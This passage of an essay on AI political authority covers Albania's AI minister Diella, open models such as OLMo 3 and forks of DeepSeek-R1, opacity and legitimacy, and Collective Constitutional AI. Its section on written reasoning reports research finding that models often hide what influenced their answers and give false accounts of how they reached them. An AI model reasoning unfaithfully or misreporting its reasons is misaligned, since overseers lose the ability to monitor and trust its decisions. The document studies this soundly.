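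That example is less persuasive than his general argument, because an official who uses contracts to win allies is hard to distinguish from one who uses them to reward friends. The AKSHI officials are accused of abusing the same discretion that Livermore wants to protect. But the case supports him in another way, because prosecutors acted against the leaders of an agency under the prime minister, and a losing bidder kept filing appeals. If the kidnapping allegation is true, someone considered those appeals a serious obstacle.

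Livermore accepts that better design can reduce bias and increase transparency, but says that even the best algorithm would not prevent the loss of human resistance. His argument is close to an objection to all AI authority, since any AI ruler replaces officials who could have resisted. It is not quite that general, because other people, such as judges, might still be able to resist the machine's decisions.

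### Why public ownership can make concentration worse

At present, a construction firm that wants to rig road contracts in twelve towns has to corrupt officials in all twelve, and any of them might refuse or report it. If one state system scored every bid, the firm would need only one change to the scoring. Giving more weight to previous work for the state, for example, would favour established contractors in every town and could easily pass for a sensible reform.

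A government also has powers that a company lacks, such as taxing and imprisoning people. It normally regulates the companies that build AI, but when it runs the system itself, the regulator and the operator both answer to it. European Western Balkans predicts that patronage networks in Albania could work even more efficiently behind an appearance of innovation, because the government has a monopoly on the data and no independent body checks the AI.

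Private suppliers can provide a crude check on the government. If it wanted to use Diella to punish its opponents, Microsoft or OpenAI could refuse and withdraw their technology. Albanian democracy should not depend on foreign companies, which might well choose to keep the customer. But if Albania replaced them with its own model, it would remove one of the few parties outside the government with any power over the system. That would answer the objection to developer control but strengthen the objection to concentrated power, so it would not be enough on its own.

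Centralisation could, however, make abuse easier to find. A single system can record every bid, score and rule change, whereas corrupt officials in twelve towns will try to avoid leaving a record. This would help only if someone outside the government can read the system's record and act on it.

### What courts and parliaments would have to be able to do

Defenders of public AI can point out that states have long divided power over dangerous institutions. Armies and tax offices belong to the state, but constitutions stop prime ministers from using them as they like. On this view, the remedy for concentrated power is public ownership together with courts, a legislature and other bodies that can overrule the executive.

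Albania provides some support for this reply. The anti-corruption court suspended Belinda Balluku, the deputy prime minister, who is accused of abuses in tenders. Rama asked the Constitutional Court of Albania to lift the suspension, which led to its *Decision no. 8* (2026). The judges split four to four, one vote short of the majority he needed, so the suspension stayed in force, as BalkanWeb's *Defendant for tender abuses, the Constitutional Court upholds the suspension* reports. In March 2026 the same court ruled against a government order that had temporarily blocked an online platform, because the constitution allows such restrictions only by law, according to its *Periodical Newsletter of the Constitutional Court Decisions* (2026). These rulings and the AKSHI investigation suggest that European Western Balkans was too pessimistic when it described checks and balances in Albania as largely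 non-existent.

However, these were familiar kinds of cases for the courts, which could suspend Balluku from office and read the blocking order. A change to an AI system's instructions, by contrast, might never appear in any official document. To review a contract that the system had awarded, a court would need the power to obtain the exact version that scored the bids, its instructions at the time and the data it used. A losing bidder would need much of the same information to know whether an appeal was worthwhile.

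Courts would also need to be able to stop an award before the state signed the contract, which requires officials who can still evaluate bids themselves. If the state has dismissed them all, a judge who suspends the system also suspends the purchase of medicines, and will hesitate to do so. This adds a practical reason to Livermore's case for keeping human institutions.

Parliament would need to control changes to the system. It could set by law the criteria for awarding contracts and require an office independent of the cabinet to approve each update, so that no minister could alter the system alone. It would also need someone to hold responsible. The decree makes Rama responsible for Diella as a whole, but Pérez reports that no named person is accountable for its decisions. A court can suspend an AI minister as it suspended Balluku, but this will not deter anyone unless the people behind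 the system also face consequences.

An AI system under these limits could still rule, just as a minister governs even though courts can strike down their decisions. The objection to concentration would be much weaker, mostly because of the courts and parliament rather than state ownership. The arrangement would also depend on what judges and members of parliament could find out about the system. The Albanian government has said that Diella's decisions will be auditable, but it has not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders. Even if it published everything, including the weights, a losing bidder might still not learn why another company won.

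## OLMo 3 and whether open models make their reasons public

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, released the OLMo 3 family of language models in November 2025. It published nearly everything used to make them, and it runs a public tool that links the models' answers to passages in their training data. Nobody has put OLMo 3 in charge of awarding contracts, but if a losing bidder could ever learn from published files why a system chose a competitor, it should be possible with a model this open.

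### What Ai2 published

Developers who open a model often release only the finished weights. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe releasing the whole "model flow", meaning every stage, data point and piece of software that they used to build the models. Anyone can download:

- the weights, in sizes of 7 billion and 32 billion, with saved copies from each major stage of training;
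- the pretraining text, a mix of 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers, computer code and other material;
- the post-training data, including example answers and pairs of better and worse answers;
- the code for training and testing the models and for cleaning the data;
- the logs of the training runs.

The launch announcement, Ai2's *Olmo 3*, says that the datasets have no licence restrictions. An outsider can check whether a particular website was in the training data, or take a copy of the model saved partway through training and train it differently from there. Repeating the whole training process would be harder, since Ai2 pretrained the models on up to 1,024 Nvidia H100 processors.

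Apertus is also fully open, but OLMo 3 performs better with fewer weights. In Ai2's own tests before post-training, the larger OLMo 3 model scored 43.4 on a mathematics test, while the larger Apertus scored 17.4. The reasoning version of that OLMo 3 model trailed Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on the advanced science test GPQA, scoring 58.1 against 67.3. Full openness therefore need not reduce competence as much as the first version of Apertus suggested.

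### How OlmoTrace matches an answer to the training data

Ai2's tracing tool, OlmoTrace, looks for phrases in an answer that also appear word for word in the training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool works on the previous generation of models, OLMo 2, whose training data contained 3.2 billion documents.

Reading through all of that for every answer would take far too long, so the developers prepared an index. It lists every position in the training text, sorted by the words that follow, so that passages with the same opening sit next to each other, as in a dictionary. To find the longest match starting at a given word of an answer, the tool looks up where the rest of the answer would fall in this order. One of the two neighbouring entries must share the longest opening with it. The tool does this for every position in the answer at once and then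 takes five steps:

1. It collects the longest matching phrases, leaving out any that run across the end of a sentence or sit inside a longer match.
2. It keeps the most unusual ones, about one for every 20 tokens in the answer. To measure how unusual a phrase is, it multiplies together the frequencies of its tokens in the training data. Three tokens with frequencies of 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 give one in a billion.
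3. It fetches up to ten documents that contain each phrase.
4. It merges overlapping phrases, and passages that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how many words they share with the whole question and answer, and colours the most relevant ones more strongly.

For a typical answer of 458 tokens, the tool keeps 23 phrases before merging and takes about four and a half seconds.

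### What a match shows about an answer

In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, OLMo generates "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair". OlmoTrace highlights the words and lists ten training documents that contain that exact wording. The user can open one to read the surrounding text and find the address of the original web page, which helps the user decide whether the source is reliable.

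The phrase matching does not show that those ten pages are the reason for the answer. Many other pages probably state the same fact in different words, and the model might have written the same sentence if Ai2 had deleted all ten. Liu and colleagues warn users against treating the documents as causes of the answer or as evidence for it. The launch announcement nevertheless claims that users can see "not only what the model is doing, but why", which a phrase-matching tool cannot show.

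The tool also loses track of a source when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking* tested it on code in which the researchers had renamed the variables.

*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OlmoTrace did better than a rival method on snippets of seven tokens. On snippets of more than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower at placing the true source near the top of its list, because each new name broke up the matching phrase. Language models constantly reword their training data, so a document can shape an answer without leaving a phrase to match.

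*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) studies moral judgements, which are closer to what a ruler does. It applied OlmoTrace to the moral decisions of the larger OLMo 2 model in several languages. Little of the output matched the training data. Of the tokens that did, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision. A decision takes only a few words, so its share was bound to be small. Even so, the tool provided almost no information about the decision, which is the part that would bind people.

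Other methods try to measure influence directly. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack to trace social reasoning* (2026) describes work by Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty, who use "influence functions" to estimate how much each training document shaped the model's answer to a test question. This is an advance on matching phrases, and it is possible only because the training data are public. But it explains where a disposition came from, not why the model reached a particular decision. Knowing which books a judge read as a student may help explain her outlook, but a defendant would still want to know why she convicted him.

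### Danaher's threat of algocracy

The philosopher John Danaher gives the best-known version of the opacity objection in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). He uses "algocracy" more broadly than Livermore does, for any system of government in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part. The term includes a tax office where officials audit the people that software selects, so his argument applies both to AI rule and to much milder arrangements.

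Danaher separates two worries. "Hiddenness" is the worry that organisations secretly collect and use people's data, which is mainly a matter of privacy. "Opacity" is the worry that human reason cannot follow how the system works, and he thinks this threatens legitimacy in the normative sense. His argument is short:

1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to take part in them and to understand them.
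2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits how far people can do either.
3. So this reliance threatens the legitimacy of the procedures.

Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm puts each item on any shelf with space, so very different products sit side by side. The workers know the system is meant to be efficient, but they cannot find anything without the algorithm's directions. Danaher fears that public decision-making could end up the same way through a series of individually sensible steps.

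Danaher thinks that respecting citizens as moral equals requires letting them examine and challenge the factors the tax software relies on, though they need not follow every calculation. He thinks it is not enough for them to know only that the software picks out likely evaders.

Danaher gives three reasons why such understanding is hard to achieve. Companies and governments keep their algorithms secret, machine learning produces rules that nobody wrote, and each new algorithm is built on many others. A release like OLMo 3 removes only the first obstacle. Danaher also notes that computer scientists often call a system interpretable when trained colleagues can interpret it, which is not enough for political purposes.

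In *Legitimacy and automated decisions*, the philosopher Bartek Chomanski (2022) imagines a city that must consult its residents before it changes a law. It announces the meeting widely and admits everyone, but holds it somewhere people can reach only by helicopter. The city can hardly claim to have consulted them. Learning to understand algorithms is also expensive, and most voters have little reason to do it because one vote rarely changes anything. The people most affected by welfare or pre-trial detention systems are often those who can least afford to learn. Like the meeting, OLMo 3 is formally open to everyone but out of reach for most people in practice.

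### Access to information and access to reasons

Political theorists who write about machine learning in public administration distinguish transparency from publicity. Transparency gives citizens access to information about government, which they need to take part in making the law. Publicity requires that a decision rest on reasons connecting the law with the facts of the case, and that the people it binds can find out what those reasons are.

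The theorists' example is a speeding fine. The police may fine a driver because they measured her speed and it was over the limit, but not because she drives a model of car that is statistically associated with speeding, even if she was speeding. Machine learning typically works in the second way, by grouping a case with others that resemble it.

The distinction builds on the philosopher Thomas Christiano's view that people must be able to *see* that they are treated as equals. People disagree about justice and tend to favour their own interests, so a citizen who is told that a secret process was fair has little reason to believe it. *The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) raises the same difficulty in examining whether administrative decisions driven by machine learning can be truly public.

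OLMo 3 is about as transparent as a language model can be. But if it had issued the speeding fine, the driver could download every file and find nothing that corresponds to "you were driving at 71 in a 50 zone". She would have to get the reasons from researchers who can read the weights, from the reasoning the model writes before it answers, or from a justification it writes afterwards.

### Reading reasons from the weights

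Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a model do. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the rough size of the sum, another computed its last digit, and together they produced 95. The researchers thought their methods gave a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

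Even if these interpretability methods improved until they worked every time, they would probably be better at exposing bad reasons than at supplying good ones. They might show that a feature for foreign surnames made the model more likely to refuse an applicant a benefit. That would be very useful to her, because it would prove that the official reason was false or incomplete. But they might instead show that four hundred features, none with a name in any human language, pushed her application just below the threshold. She would then have a complete causal account of the decision but no reason that she could accept or dispute.

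### The model's written reasoning

OLMo 3 has a version called Think, which writes out its reasoning step by step before it answers. This looks much more promising than the weights, because anyone who can read can follow it. If the written steps produced the decision, publishing them would do much to make the reasons for it public.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether written reasoning is faithful in this sense. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. In the rest, the models justified the answer in some other way. A model that awarded contracts could likewise be swayed by a bidder's connections but write only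 about price.

The result may apply less to harder problems. A model can often answer a multiple-choice question without writing out its reasoning, but on harder problems it may depend on the written steps, which would make them a better guide to what it is doing. Still, the difficulty remains in newer models. In September 2026 OpenAI stated that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its most advanced public model, had become harder to monitor.

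Openness helps here because outsiders can run the hint test on OLMo 3 as often as they like and examine the data used to train it to write its reasoning. They could then say how far to trust that reasoning in general, but they would still have to guess whether to trust it for any single decision.

### Justifications written afterwards

A government could also ask the model to explain each decision afterwards, but the explanation may not match how the model reached the decision, as the addition example shows. When asked how it had added the two numbers, Claude described the school method of carrying the one. The explanation was clear and the method would have given 95, but the model had not used it.

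This hardly matters for sums, because anyone can check the answer, but it matters a great deal for awarding a contract. A capable language model can write equally good letters explaining why company A won and why company B did, so a good letter is weak evidence that the decision had a good basis.

A more testable kind of explanation describes what would have changed the result, for example "if you had earned twice as much, you would have received the loan". Chomanski objects that people need technical skill to know whether such statements are accurate, so the problem of understanding remains in another form. With an open model, though, the applicant's lawyer could pay someone to change the income and run the same model again, which takes much less work than learning how the model works. The result would give the applicant something definite to dispute, but it would not show that income *ought*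 to matter that much.

### Human officials are opaque too

Nobody can inspect a judge's brain either, and judges' accounts of their decisions are not always reliable. Chomanski cites studies of bail hearings in which judges listed many considerations, including the defendant's ties to the community, but mostly followed the prosecutor's recommendation. He concludes that people who contrast transparent officials with opaque machines are comparing an ideal human with a real machine.

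Chomanski develops the point through stories about Queen Oona, who judges her subjects. Irrelevant matters, such as whether her polo team has lost, affect her decisions. With experience she acquires an intuition that makes her much more accurate, although she cannot always explain it. Chomanski thinks we should welcome this, and that we should then also welcome it if she became equally accurate by deferring to a court sage who never explains herself. The sage stands for an opaque algorithm. He would also weaken the requirement of understanding, so that a lack of it makes a government less legitimate but not illegitimate. Since most voters do not understand how their government decides things, he suggests judging algorithmic government mainly by its results.

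The bail studies cast serious doubt on the claim that courts routinely disclose the true causes of their decisions. An open model could even do better than a judge in one respect, because people can rerun it on the same case with only the defendant's surname changed, which they can't do with a judge.

The stories about Oona prove less, because she is queen in all of them. They show at most that people with no choice of ruler would prefer a more accurate one, not what would entitle the sage to rule, which is the question Estlund raises about experts. A judge's stated reasons are useful even when they are not her actual reasons. They go on the record, a higher court can overturn the decision if the reasons are bad, and other defendants can demand the same treatment. An AI ruler's reasons could be useful in the same way only if someone had the power to hold the ruler to them.

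### Whether a sound justification is enough

This suggests a more ambitious reply, that public reason may require only that a decision have a sound public justification, whether or not that justification caused it. Members of parliament might ban lead in petrol partly to protect children and partly because some of them own shares in a company that makes a substitute. The ban would still be justified, and citizens could debate it without knowing anyone's motives. If an AI legislator proposed the same ban with the same argument, citizens could judge it on the same terms.

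This seems right for general laws. A law applies to everyone and stays in force for years, so critics have time to test the argument for it. The reply also works for individual decisions where the rules leave little room for choice. If the driver's speed and the limit are both on record, they justify the fine whatever happened inside the system.

It works much less well where the rules leave a lot of discretion. Suppose five bids for a hospital wing meet every requirement, and the system must by law choose the one of highest quality. There is a good argument for each. The losing bidders want to know that nothing improper decided the outcome, so the actual cause of the choice matters. Investigators could look for a pattern across many awards, as researchers did with the bail judges, and check whether the quality criteria the system cites predict who wins. This might reveal systematic favouritism,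 but probably not an isolated crooked award.

The theorists who distinguish publicity from transparency would let a public body use a system that cannot give reasons, if the decision to introduce it was public and reasoned and if people, not machines, hear the appeals. This is sensible for an agency that applies laws made by an elected parliament. It would also suit AI rule in a limited area, such as procurement, with human courts above it. It does much less to justify an AI legislator, because the agency's decisions owe their legitimacy to the elected lawmakers whose aims it serves, and an AI legislator would have replaced those lawmakers.

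### Volkov on duties and rights

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, thinks Danaher's argument moves too quickly from opacity to illegitimacy, because opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads the government to violate the public's rights or its obligations to the public. A minister who conceals her reasons, for instance, may be escaping her duty to answer to parliament. But algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to have such duties in the relevant sense. Volkov concludes that the standards for judging human governments do not apply to algorithms with quite the same force, and that opponents of algocracy need new arguments.

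The first half of this argument is persuasive. Few citizens understand the models that weather services use, and hardly anyone thinks this wrongs them. People have a legitimate complaint about a model's opacity when they have a right to an explanation and cannot get one.

The second half is harder to accept. Software may have no duties, but a prisoner has a right against the state that locked her up to know why she is in prison, and she keeps that right when the state hands the decision to a machine. If automation cancelled the state's duty to explain, governments would have a reason to automate the decisions they least want to explain. An AI might one day rule with no human government behind it, and then perhaps nobody would owe the prisoner an answer. But a ruler that cannot owe its subjects anything seems to have just as much to justify, and a weaker claim to their obedience. This would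 be an objection to AI authority as such, and possibly one of the new arguments that Volkov asks for.

If the state does owe the explanation, publishing a model meets only part of that obligation. The state would also have to prove that the published model is the one that made the decision, because anyone can alter an open model, including the ministry that runs it.

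## DeepSeek-R1 and its altered copies: can a model that anyone may change hold authority?

The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, and within months two American companies had published copies that answer political questions differently. This is good evidence that others can change an open model's values after its developer releases it. But if R1 had been setting taxes, people would have needed to know which copy to obey.

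### One model, three sets of answers

DeepSeek (2025) claimed that R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's reasoning model o1. The company released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and sell the model, but did not publish the training data. The European Open Source AI Index's *DeepSeek R1* records only the company's claim that pretraining used 14.8 trillion tokens of Chinese and English text. R1 is therefore an open-weight model, but not a fully open one like Apertus or OLMo 3.

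Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, collected a large set of prompts that R1 refuses to answer but other models do not, on topics that are politically sensitive in China. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published a retrained copy of R1 called R1 1776. In *R1 1776*, the company says it aimed to remove "Chinese Communist Party censorship" while keeping the model's ability to reason. It identified about 300 censored topics and tested the copy on more than 1,000 examples, using both people and language models as judges. It reported that the copy dealt with these topics fully and was as good at mathematics and reasoning as the original. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* points out that Perplexity did not say exactly where it got the replacement answers.

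Microsoft followed that spring with its own copy, MAI-DS-R1, intended to reduce the restrictions that matched the Chinese Communist Party's line and to strengthen protection against harmful output. Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues tested all three versions on about 3,300 prompts on blocked topics, in 11 languages. Microsoft's copy answered 99.3% of them and Perplexity's answered 99.1%. The original answered about 45%, judging by Microsoft's statement that its copy did 2.2 times as well. In a separate test with 320 harmful requests, Microsoft's copy produced harmful content at most half as often as either of the others. Both companies were testing their own products, and a high response rate does not show that the answers were accurate or fair.

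The two copies also differ from each other. When Microsoft's researchers asked for the lyrics of Billy Joel's "Piano Man", R1 and R1 1776 supplied them, while Microsoft's copy declined because of copyright.

### How many copies there are and how they differ

Perplexity's page lists 285 retrained versions of R1 and another 11 of R1 1776. Smaller models have far more. Hugging Face (2026), the main site for sharing open models, counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models in March 2026. By August its count was 151,448, with about 200 added each day, according to Constellation Research. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports that Alibaba claims more than 300,000. The totals depend on what counts as a derivative, since many are only compressed copies.

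Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, compared altered models with their parents across 1.86 million models on the site. The licence had changed in 15% of cases and the stated task in 23%, and the documentation was about half as long. These differences in labelling reveal little about how a copy would decide a case. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) tested behaviour by giving the same prompts to a range of retrained models. Some complied, some refused, some refused at first and then complied, and others became incoherent.

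*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found more consistency, with models from the same family refusing at similar rates over several generations. But it compared successive releases by the same developers, such as Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, so it shows that developers are consistent and is weaker evidence about what happens when other people alter their models.

Retraining can also change values that nobody meant to change. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes models retrained only to like sports teams from certain parts of the United States. They came to support both gun rights and abortion more than the original model did. The retrained models were also less coherent, so some of the shift may be noise. Still, a ministry that retrained an AI ruler to handle a new tax form would have to check that the AI's views on sentencing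 had not changed.

### What forking offers against developer control

DeepSeek chose what R1 would say about Taiwan, but people who rejected its choice could take the model and change it. People who object to a closed model can only stop using it, and they can also lose access against their will. Keegan reports, in a news item published alongside *Perplexity claims to have purged Chinese censorship and propaganda*, that in June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that the company switched them off for everyone. The ban was brief, but a country that relied on such a model to assess taxes could not have done so while it lasted. No foreign company or government could switch off an open model that the country ran on its own computers.

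Openness is therefore a strong answer to the objection that a company imposes its values on everyone, because no owner can impose values on people who are able to leave.

Few people could leave by retraining R1 themselves, and most who rejected DeepSeek's answers had to choose between Perplexity's copy and Microsoft's. Keegan adds that nobody can tell what other slants remain in R1 1776 on subjects its makers did not test. A copy also needs someone to run it. OpenRouter's *MAI DS R1*, a listing on a marketplace where companies sell access to models, shows that no provider there has offered Microsoft's copy since December 2025. The weights still exist, but they are of little use to someone who has only a laptop.

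### Two tax bills for one household

Suppose an AI system sets income tax under a published principle that people should pay according to their means, and two forks of the system are in circulation. A household earns 80,000 a year and spends 20,000 of that on care for a disabled parent. Fork A deducts the care money on the grounds that the household never really had it to spend. It taxes the remaining 60,000 at 20% and charges 12,000, which is 15% of the household's income. Fork B treats care as one expense among many, taxes the full 80,000 at 20% and charges 16,000.

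Both forks apply the same principle but differ over what it requires, as reasonable people do. The household still has to pay a specific amount.

Joseph Raz's account of authority explains what has gone wrong. He compares an authority to an arbitrator, who weighs the reasons on each side of a dispute and decides it. The two parties should then act on the decision instead of weighing the same reasons again, or there was no point in going to the arbitrator. Raz concludes that people must be able to identify an authority's directive without reopening the question it was meant to settle. The household can't tell which fork's bill is the real one without asking which fork is right about the cost of care, and the tax system was supposed to decide that.

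Raz's view ties legitimacy to people's own reasons. Because those reasons differ, his view may support letting each person follow the fork that serves them best on a matter such as diet. But many of people's reasons for paying tax are reasons to do their part in a common scheme, such as funding a hospital, and a separate authority for each household cannot organise that scheme.

Thomas Hobbes argues more bluntly for a single public judgement. People who disagree will each claim that reason is on their side, and since there is no natural judge, they must appoint one or fight. He compares those who insist on their own reason to card players who want trumps to be whichever suit they hold most of. Someone who chooses a fork after seeing both bills is doing much the same.

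In Immanuel Kant's version, people who enforced their own view of what is right would subject others to a private judgement, even if everyone meant well and no one was selfish or violent. He argues that only a public authority acting in everyone's name can settle the matter. This is more demanding than Hobbes's argument, because a single answer is not enough. A closed model owned by one company would send every household one clear bill, but the judgement behind it would still be private.

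People also need to know the rules in advance. The household may take out a mortgage because it expects to pay 12,000 in tax. Hugging Face found that interest in an open model lasts about six weeks on average. Parliaments change taxes too, but they announce the change and when it takes effect.

An open model may still be able to hold authority. Altered copies are a problem only if nothing settles which version has authority. Anyone can print an altered copy of the tax code, but this does not make the law uncertain, because people know that the copy is not the law.

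### An official version

Parliament could pass an act that makes fork A the official tax model. The act could identify the model by its hash, a short code computed from the whole file. Changing even one weight would almost certainly change the code. The household would then owe 12,000. Supporters of fork B could still run and praise it, but they would have to pay the tax calculated using fork A.

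Making one version of the model official solves the problem of authority, but it takes away the right to leave for another version, which made openness such a good answer to developer control. Someone who detests the official model's values is as bound by them as they would be by a closed model's.

The official model's authority therefore depends mostly on who has the power to designate it. If the model were closed, but an elected parliament had written its values and could replace it, the complaint that a company rules would be fairly weak. Now suppose a general had designated a completely open model after a coup. Hardly anyone would think it had a right to rule just because every citizen could download it. Weights gain legal authority in the same way a text does. Legal philosophers have long held that a text becomes law because officials accept some rule about what counts as law, which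 H. L. A. Hart called the rule of recognition.

Openness is still useful under this arrangement. An opposition party could run fork B on anonymous tax records and publish who would have paid more and who less, which would improve the debate about replacing fork A. Parliament could also have the model altered without asking its original developer.

But a large supply of forks also tempts leaders to choose one for partisan advantage. A prime minister who could designate a model by decree might test forty, pick the one that favours his own voters, and present it as neutral, without anyone having to tamper with it. To prevent this, the choice would have to follow a public procedure, with the criteria fixed before anyone saw the results.

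### A choice of versions

Each household could also choose which fork governs it. Commercial arbitration is a little like this, since companies can agree in advance on who will judge their disputes. Some people hope that a choice of AIs would remove coercion from government altogether.

If households may choose which fork sets their taxes, revenue will predictably fall. Suppose 100 households each earn 80,000, and 40 of them spend 20,000 on care. Under fork B, the 100 households pay 1.6 million in total. If everyone may choose, the 40 move to fork A and the total falls to 1.44 million. If somebody then publishes a fork that charges 5%, everyone moves to that one. The state could prevent this by setting a minimum tax or approving only certain forks, but whoever made those rules would be the real authority.

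Letting people choose their own fork works better where one person's decision has little effect on others. Even there, it fails when people with different forks come into conflict. Lebanon lets its recognised religious communities apply their own family law, and a marriage between members of two communities raises the question of whose law governs it. A landlord and a tenant with different AI judges would need a third judge, whom at least one of them had not chosen. This arrangement gives up the power to bind people who dislike a decision, and much of politics consists of such decisions.

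### A frozen version

Parliament could instead adopt one version and forbid anyone, including itself, to change it. The household could then plan decades ahead, and no prime minister could switch to a fork they preferred.

But nobody could correct a frozen model's mistakes. If researchers discovered that it overtaxed widows, it would go on doing so. It would also have to tax kinds of income that did not exist when its developers trained it. People born after the freeze would live under values chosen by an earlier generation, with no lawful way to revise them.

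A frozen model with published weights would also be easy to game. A tax adviser could run it on a thousand descriptions of the same income and file the one that produced the lowest bill. Parliaments fight this sort of avoidance by closing loopholes every year, but nobody could close them in a frozen model. Keeping the weights secret would make the search harder, but it would give up the openness that people wanted.

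A more sensible arrangement would freeze the model for each tax year and let parliament replace it on a fixed date, after public notice. This is a form of official designation, and it would give the household most of the stability it needs.

### Who can run a large open model

R1 has 671 billion weights. It uses only about 37 billion of them for each token, according to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), but a computer normally has to keep all of them in memory. Perplexity published its copy in a format that uses two bytes per weight, so the whole model needs about 1,340 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 processor usually has 80 gigabytes of memory, so loading the model would take at least 17 of them. Compression greatly reduces the memory needed, though it can also change the model's answers. The largest open models have since grown. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released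 in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the investor Tunguz.

A state can easily afford this. The cost matters more for those who would monitor the state, such as opposition parties, newspapers and the household's lawyer. Most people who use open models use much smaller ones. Lambert and Brand found that models with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about 75% of downloads.

Openness has spread power in some ways. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40% to 60% of downloads of open models before late 2022, and that their share then fell sharply as independent developers and Chinese companies gained users. But power may be concentrating again, because by February 2026 Qwen was the basis for 69% of new derivatives, according to Lambert and Brand. Very few organisations can create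 a model worth altering, and if they stopped publishing, the thousands of people who can alter one would have only ageing copies to work with.

Open models also trail closed ones, so a state cannot at present have both the strongest system and the freedom to alter it. Tunguz describes the two as nearly level for about a year after R1's release, until new closed models pulled ahead in 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 in September 2026 on the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from several tests. Xiaomi reported a score of 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the leading open-weight model at the time. Nobody knows how this gap of about 12 points would affect the quality of tax decisions.

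### Checking which model is in office

The hash in the act of parliament identifies the official file, but the household sees only a bill from the tax office's computers. The office might be running another version, or the official one with secret instructions added.

A service can return something different from what its model would produce. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested R1 on 646 sensitive topics through DeepSeek's own service. The service sometimes returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer, which suggests a filter outside the model that someone who downloaded the weights would not have found. Such differences can also be innocent. In 2024 Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and found that the distribution of answers from 11 of them differed measurably from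 that of the published weights. One likely cause is that providers compressed the models to save money.

Their method compares many answers from the service with many from the published model. It could catch a tax office that had replaced the official model for everyone, but it would probably miss one that used a different model only for journalists. To catch selective changes like that, each household has to be able to check its own bill. The tax office could print the model's hash, the full instructions, the household's data and the number used to set the model's random choices on each bill. Anyone with the published weights could then rerun the case. The office would also need to specify the software and the type of processor, because small differences in rounding can change the model's answer.

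Two other methods avoid rerunning the case. Some processors can issue a signed statement of which files they have loaded, though people then have to trust the manufacturer. Cryptographers have designed mathematical proofs that an answer came from a particular set of weights, but for large models these still take far more computing than the answer.

Rerunning cases is the simplest of these checks. Each month, a court or university could rerun a random sample of bills, chosen by someone other than the tax office, along with any bill that a taxpayer disputed. Households would not each need to own 17 processors.

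## Collective Constitutional AI: training a model on principles chosen by about 1,000 Americans

If parliament makes one version of a model official, somebody has to write the values that version applies. In Switzerland, researchers wrote them and members of the public rated the finished text. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that works on public input into AI, instead invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them. They then trained a model on the result. Huang, Liao and colleagues, who describe the work in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), believe it was the first time anyone had trained a large language model on principles gathered from the public.

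### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and region, though not by race, which its tools did not track. The researchers admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. In pilots without this filter, participants submitted off-topic or incoherent statements. The filter also excluded people who never talk about AI but may still be affected by its decisions.

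Participants used Polis, an open-source website for large online consultations. They could agree, disagree or pass on short statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". After 30 votes they could add statements for others to vote on, but they did not debate. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

CIP removed statements that were duplicates, nonsense, hateful, irrelevant or technically impossible, leaving 275. The researchers kept the ones with the broadest support, merged those that overlapped and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful." The finished constitution had 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's own.

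Anthropic then trained one model on each constitution using Constitutional AI, a method it had developed. The model writes two answers to a prompt, and a grader model picks the one that better fits a given principle. These choices guide the reinforcement learning. The two models were otherwise the same, so any difference between them should come from the constitutions.

### The consensus score

Under simple majority voting, one large bloc could have written the whole constitution. To prevent this, the researchers used a measure called group-aware consensus. Polis compares how people vote across all the statements and puts those who vote alike in the same group. It found two groups here, so a statement's score was:

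score = (share of group A who agree) × (share of group B who agree)

If there were more groups, their shares would be multiplied in too. The score is 0 if nobody in one of the groups agrees and 1 if everyone in every group agrees. The 275 statements scored between 0.04 and 0.96, with a median of 0.70, and the effective cut-off was 0.723.

Suppose 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one agree with a statement. Its score is 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38, so it fails. Yet about 76% of all participants agree with it, because the larger group contains nearly two-thirds of them.

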